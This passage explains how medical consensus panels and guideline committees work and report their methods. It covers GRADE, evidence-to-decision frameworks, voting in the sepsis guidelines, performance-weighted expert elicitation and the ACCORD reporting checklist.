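The program that replaced the conferences began before the last one was held. In 2012 the Office of Disease Prevention started holding Evidence-Based Methodology Workshops, which it renamed Pathways to Prevention in 2013. According to Murray, the workshops were meant to identify methodological and scientific weaknesses in a field and help researchers move it forward, using an unbiased assessment of the evidence on a complex clinical issue.

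The NIH says the workshops are based on lessons from the consensus programme. They are most like the state-of-the-science conferences it had just abandoned, because their main product is a list of what researchers still need to find out. The workshops advise the NIH and other funders on which studies to pay for, whereas consensus panels advised doctors on whether to use a treatment. This role suits a research agency better, and success no longer depends on changing the habits of hundreds of thousands of doctors, but the workshops don't help patients who need treatment before those studies are finished.

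It is unclear whether the Pathways to Prevention workshops are still running at the end of 2026. The office's own history, which goes up to 2024, records when the NIH retired the consensus programme and a training course for journalists, but gives no end date for the workshops. They had therefore probably not been formally closed by then, although a programme can remain officially open for some time without holding any meetings.

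## How should a panel be run and reported today?

The medical societies and public agencies that now write most guidelines usually judge how good the evidence is separately from how firmly to recommend a treatment, whereas NIH statements tended to combine the two judgements. Many of these societies and agencies use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international group of methodologists began developing in 2000.

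Reviewers first rate the certainty of the evidence on each important outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start as high and observational studies as low. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as a flawed design, conflicting results or too few patients, and can raise it for observational studies, for instance if the effect is very large. The panel then makes a strong recommendation if the benefits clearly outweigh the harms and other drawbacks, or a weak one (also called conditional) if the balance is less clear. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) advises that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. The studies of strong advice on weak evidence found that many panels have not kept to this.

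A panel can also be fairly certain of an effect and still make a weak recommendation if patients value the outcomes differently, as with mammography for women in their forties.

### From a trial to a recommendation

Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues (2016), in *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks*, describe a form on which a panel records its judgement on each of 12 criteria, along with the evidence for it. The criteria are:

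- how serious the problem is
- the size of the desirable effects, the size of the undesirable effects, and the certainty of the evidence on both
- how much patients value the outcomes, and whether the balance favours the treatment
- the cost, the certainty of the evidence on cost, and cost-effectiveness
- fairness between groups, acceptability and feasibility.

In their example, a panel for a national health system considers whether patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, should switch from warfarin to a newer drug, dabigatran. Warfarin prevents clots but requires frequent blood tests. The evidence is a two-year comparison of 12,098 patients in one trial.

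| Outcome | Difference per 1,000 patients on dabigatran | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke or a clot elsewhere | 11 fewer (6 to 15 fewer) | Moderate |
| Death | 8 fewer (17 fewer to 1 more) | Moderate |
| Major bleeding | 4 fewer (12 fewer to 6 more) | Moderate |
| Heart attack | 4 more (0 to 9 more) | Low |

None of the ratings is high, because patients and doctors knew who was taking warfarin, which could have made dabigatran look better than it was. The rating for heart attacks is lower still because few occurred.

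The panel then considers patients' values. A systematic review found that people typically consider a stroke about three times as bad as a major bleed in the gut, which favours dabigatran. But the drug would cost an extra €30 million a year for 66,000 patients, or about €455 each. Patients whose warfarin treatment is already well controlled would have about as many strokes on either drug, and for them dabigatran is not cost-effective. The panel therefore makes a weak recommendation to switch patients who take warfarin as prescribed but whose clotting is still poorly controlled, and a weak recommendation against switching everyone else.

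A reader who disagrees with the panel can see where their views differ. Someone who pays nothing for the drug and hates blood tests could accept every figure and still want to switch, which would be consistent with the panel's reasons.

A panel that uses the form still has to exercise judgement and check its work. Under GRADE, the overall certainty is the lowest rating among the outcomes that are critical to the decision. Alonso-Coello and colleagues list heart attacks as a critical outcome and rate the evidence on them as low certainty, yet they rate the overall certainty as moderate. They report uniformly positive feedback from panels, but they are part of the group that developed the system. The main complaint they mention is that the forms are complex and take extra resources to prepare.

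### Voting on four sepsis treatments

GRADE does not prescribe how panellists should reach agreement. Jaeschke's *Use of GRADE grid to reach decisions on clinical practice guidelines* describes a five-option ballot, from "definitely do it" to "definitely don't do it", for cases where discussion fails. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign used this ballot for its 2008 guidelines on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Members voted anonymously after hearing the evidence and the main arguments.

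The campaign's rules applied when members still disagreed on a question. A recommendation for or against a treatment needed the support of at least 50 per cent, with less than 20 per cent preferring the alternative. For the recommendation to be strong, at least 70 per cent had to vote for a strong one. The last column below shows the result of applying these rules to the votes.

| Treatment | Definitely do | Probably do | No recommendation | Probably don't | Definitely don't | Result under the rules |
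|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids when blood pressure responds poorly to treatment | 5 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Weak, for |
| Steroids when blood pressure responds | 0 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 | None |
| Preventive antibiotics for patients on ventilators | 0 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 | None |
| Activated protein C for patients at high risk of death | 6 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Weak, for |

On the second question, 57 per cent opposed steroids but 24 per cent favoured them, above the 20 per cent limit. Jaeschke nevertheless describes the two steroid votes as showing a clear preference for weak recommendations. A subcommittee had proposed strong recommendations, for steroids in the first group and against them in the second, but the ballot showed that few members agreed.

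Activated protein C, a drug that reduces clotting, is an example where we can trace a panel's decision from the evidence to the vote and what followed. *A meta-analysis of controlled trials of recombinant human activated protein C therapy* (Wiedermann and Kaneider, 2005) combined two trials with 4,329 patients. The relative risk of dying within 28 days was 0.92, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.02, so the drug may have had no effect. It did not reduce deaths among lower-risk patients, so the case for it rested on the 1,141 patients classed as higher-risk by a standard severity score. In the first trial, 31 per cent of higher-risk patients died on the drug, compared with 44 per cent on placebo.

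Of the 22 voters, 21 favoured using the drug in high-risk patients, but only six (27 per cent) wanted a strong recommendation, so the panel made a weak one. *Current concept of abdominal sepsis* reports that in a later trial in patients with septic shock, 26.4 per cent died on the drug and 24.4 per cent on placebo, and the drug left the market.

The panel was right to be cautious about the strength of its advice, but nearly all its members were wrong about the direction. They had all seen the same promising subgroup result, so voting could not correct their shared error.

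The ballot saved time. Members needed less than two minutes per question, and the votes ended arguments that had gone on for months by email and in meetings. Jaeschke and most of his co-authors had taken part in the campaign, so their approval is not independent. They also acknowledge that open voting might restrain members with a conflict of interest. This drawback of anonymity mattered because critics had accused the previous guidelines of drug industry influence.

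### How much advice on running a panel rests on research?

GRADE deals mainly with the evidence and the recommendation. For the rest of a panel's work, the fullest advice is still the 1998 review by Murphy and colleagues, who graded the support for each of their conclusions. A means clear research evidence, B limited research evidence, and C experienced common sense. These are some of the main points:

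| Conclusion | Support |
|---|---|
| Specialists favour the treatments they know best, so interpret a guideline in light of the panel's specialties | A |
| Two or more rating rounds bring views closer together, with an unclear effect on accuracy | A |
| Leaving out members with extreme views can markedly change the result | A |
| Report the spread of members' judgements as well as the average | A |
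| Give all members a review of the research early on | B |
| Choose similar members to find common ground, and different ones to explore uncertainty | B |
| Limit the influence of members' status | B |
| Don't give some members' views more weight without a clear empirical basis | B |
| Involve methodologists in reviewing the literature | C |
| Present the evidence in an accessible form, such as tables | C |
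| Use a good facilitator | C |
| Choose members who reflect the people the guideline is meant to influence | C |

Only four of the review's 24 conclusions have an A, the grade for the strongest support, while nine have a B and 11 have a C. The best-supported conclusions are mostly warnings about what can sway a panel, and an organiser can't learn from them how to get a more accurate answer.

Later research has strengthened some of this advice and weakened some. The English experiment supports giving every panel a literature review, because groups that had one agreed more often with the research. Murphy and colleagues thought, as a matter of common sense, that in a large enough group it hardly matters which members of a specialty take part. The hysterectomy panels tested that year give reason to doubt this, though nine members may be too few for the claim to apply.

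### What did British guideline committees think of formal methods?

British guideline committees usually reach agreement informally. *Committee experiences of using formal consensus in healthcare guidelines* describes two committees that tried a version of the nominal group technique. Researchers interviewed 12 committee members and technical staff beforehand, and nine of them again afterwards.

Participants thought the method drew more people into the discussion, made better use of evidence other than trials and gave the decisions more credibility. One liked that members could register disagreement without being singled out. Participants also thought a good chair and enough time for discussion were essential. Doctors tended to find the discussions long and frustrating, while pharmacists and dieticians valued them.

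The technical staff had to write the statements for members to rate, which was a lot of work. They took some from existing guidelines, and one member complained of ending up with "a set of bland statements" about already accepted practice. A panel that rates other panels' conclusions will probably agree, but its agreement adds little evidence that those conclusions are right.

Some participants noticed little difference from an ordinary meeting, partly because the topics were not very controversial. They suggested keeping the method for weak or disputed evidence, or for committees with limited expertise. This seems reasonable given the extra work. But the study can't show that the method improved the recommendations, because it was a small feasibility study and no other committee answered the same questions informally for comparison.

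### Asking panellists for probabilities

Nobody could score the 22 sepsis voters individually when the later trial reported, because "probably do it" doesn't predict a particular result. Suppose the organisers had also asked each member for the probability that fewer patients would die in the drug group than in the placebo group. A common measure for such forecasts is the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

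The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. More patients died on the drug, so the outcome was 0. A member who had said 80 per cent would score 0.64, and one who had said 55 per cent would score 0.30, where lower is better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. A single score proves little, since a sensible forecaster will sometimes be unlucky, but scores over dozens of questions would show whose confidence to trust.

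Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to use such a record when combining experts' estimates. The organisers mix the questions they care about with others from the same field whose answers they know or soon will. For each quantity, every expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The organisers then score each expert on two things:

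- **Calibration** is how well the stated probabilities match what happens. With ten test questions, about nine true values should fall inside an expert's ranges. If only five do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about once in 600 tries.
- **Information** is how narrow the ranges are. This stops experts from doing well by giving ranges so wide that they are useless.

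An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration can get a weight of zero. Murphy and colleagues thought unequal weights needed an empirical basis, which these scores provide.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the result. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33. If the two were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in 1,000. However, Cooke was evaluating his own method. The check also used only questions with known answers, and people who do well on those may not do well on the questions that matter.

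The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which researchers at the University of Melbourne helped to develop, adds a discussion. Experts first research a question and answer it alone, giving a lowest value, a highest value, a best estimate and how sure they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. They then see everyone's anonymous answers and discuss the reasons and any ambiguity in the question. Finally, they answer again in private, and the organisers average the second answers without requiring the experts to agree.

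Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups. The pooled answers were almost always better than individuals' answers, which fits the earlier experiments on averaging. Discussion improved both the pooled and the individual answers.

A medical panel could use either procedure for the factual parts of its task, such as estimating how many strokes a drug will prevent, and vote separately on the recommendation, which also depends on values.

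### What should a panel disclose?

Readers can judge a panel only if its report describes what it did. *Existing guidance on reporting of consensus methodology* (van Zuuren, Logullo and colleagues, 2022) found just 18 publications that commented on how well researchers report consensus methods, 14 of them about Delphi alone. According to most of them, reporting could be better. The missing details included how the organisers chose the panel and protected anonymity, what counted as consensus, how many people answered each round and what feedback members received. None of the 18 gave guidance on reporting the role of patients or the steering committee.

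This review led to a 35-item checklist, which Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) present in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*. It applies to any consensus method in health research, including conferences. Of the 35 items, 21 concern methods. Authors should report, among other things:

- why they used a consensus method, and which one
- who chose the panellists, by what criteria, and what part patients or the public played
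- what evidence the panel received
- how they defined consensus, and why
- whether responses were anonymous, and whether the organisers took part in decisions
- how many panellists answered at each step, and which items they changed or dropped
- any departures from the original plan
- conflicts of interest, how they managed them, and what the funder did.

NIH panels would have struggled to meet the fourth item, since the programme never defined consensus. ACCORD is less demanding on one of the best-supported points of the 1998 review, because it allows authors to report the final result as averages or medians alone, which would hide disagreement within the panel.

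Gattrell and colleagues developed the checklist using the Delphi method. Of 133 people invited, 72 agreed to take part and 51 completed the third round. Each item needed at least 80 per cent approval in two rounds. The item on patients and the public failed, with 76 per cent in the last round, but the 11-member steering committee unanimously restored it. The committee had good reasons, and the authors disclosed the decision, but it shows why readers need to know whether organisers can overrule a panel.

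A complete report can still describe a poor panel. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024) warn in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* that the ACCORD checklist is not a tool for rating the quality of a study. For example, a team could satisfy the item on panellist selection by reporting that it chose its own friends.

It is too early to tell whether the ACCORD checklist has improved reporting. Winchester, Rolfe and colleagues counted 105 citations of it in its first year, 71 of them in consensus studies (*Challenges in Achieving Uptake and Journal Endorsement of the ACcurate COnsensus Reporting*). Three of the journals they contacted required it for such studies, and three more encouraged it. But they did not check whether the studies that cited the checklist had followed it, and no one else seems to have published such a check.

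The closest evidence comes from ear, nose and throat medicine. Urbanelli, Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology*, assessed 86 papers against DELPHISTAR, a separate checklist for Delphi studies, and rated only three as good for completeness. They also checked for possible bias and found that 81 papers had set criteria for consensus, but only 47 clearly explained how the organisers selected the panel, 26 guaranteed anonymity and 16 had a rule for when to stop. They searched for papers eight months after ACCORD appeared, so most of the papers probably predate it and can't show its effect.

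None of the 86 teams split its panel in two to see whether both halves would reach the same conclusions. The panels averaged 29 members, so many teams could have done this without recruiting anyone else, by showing each half feedback only from its own members.
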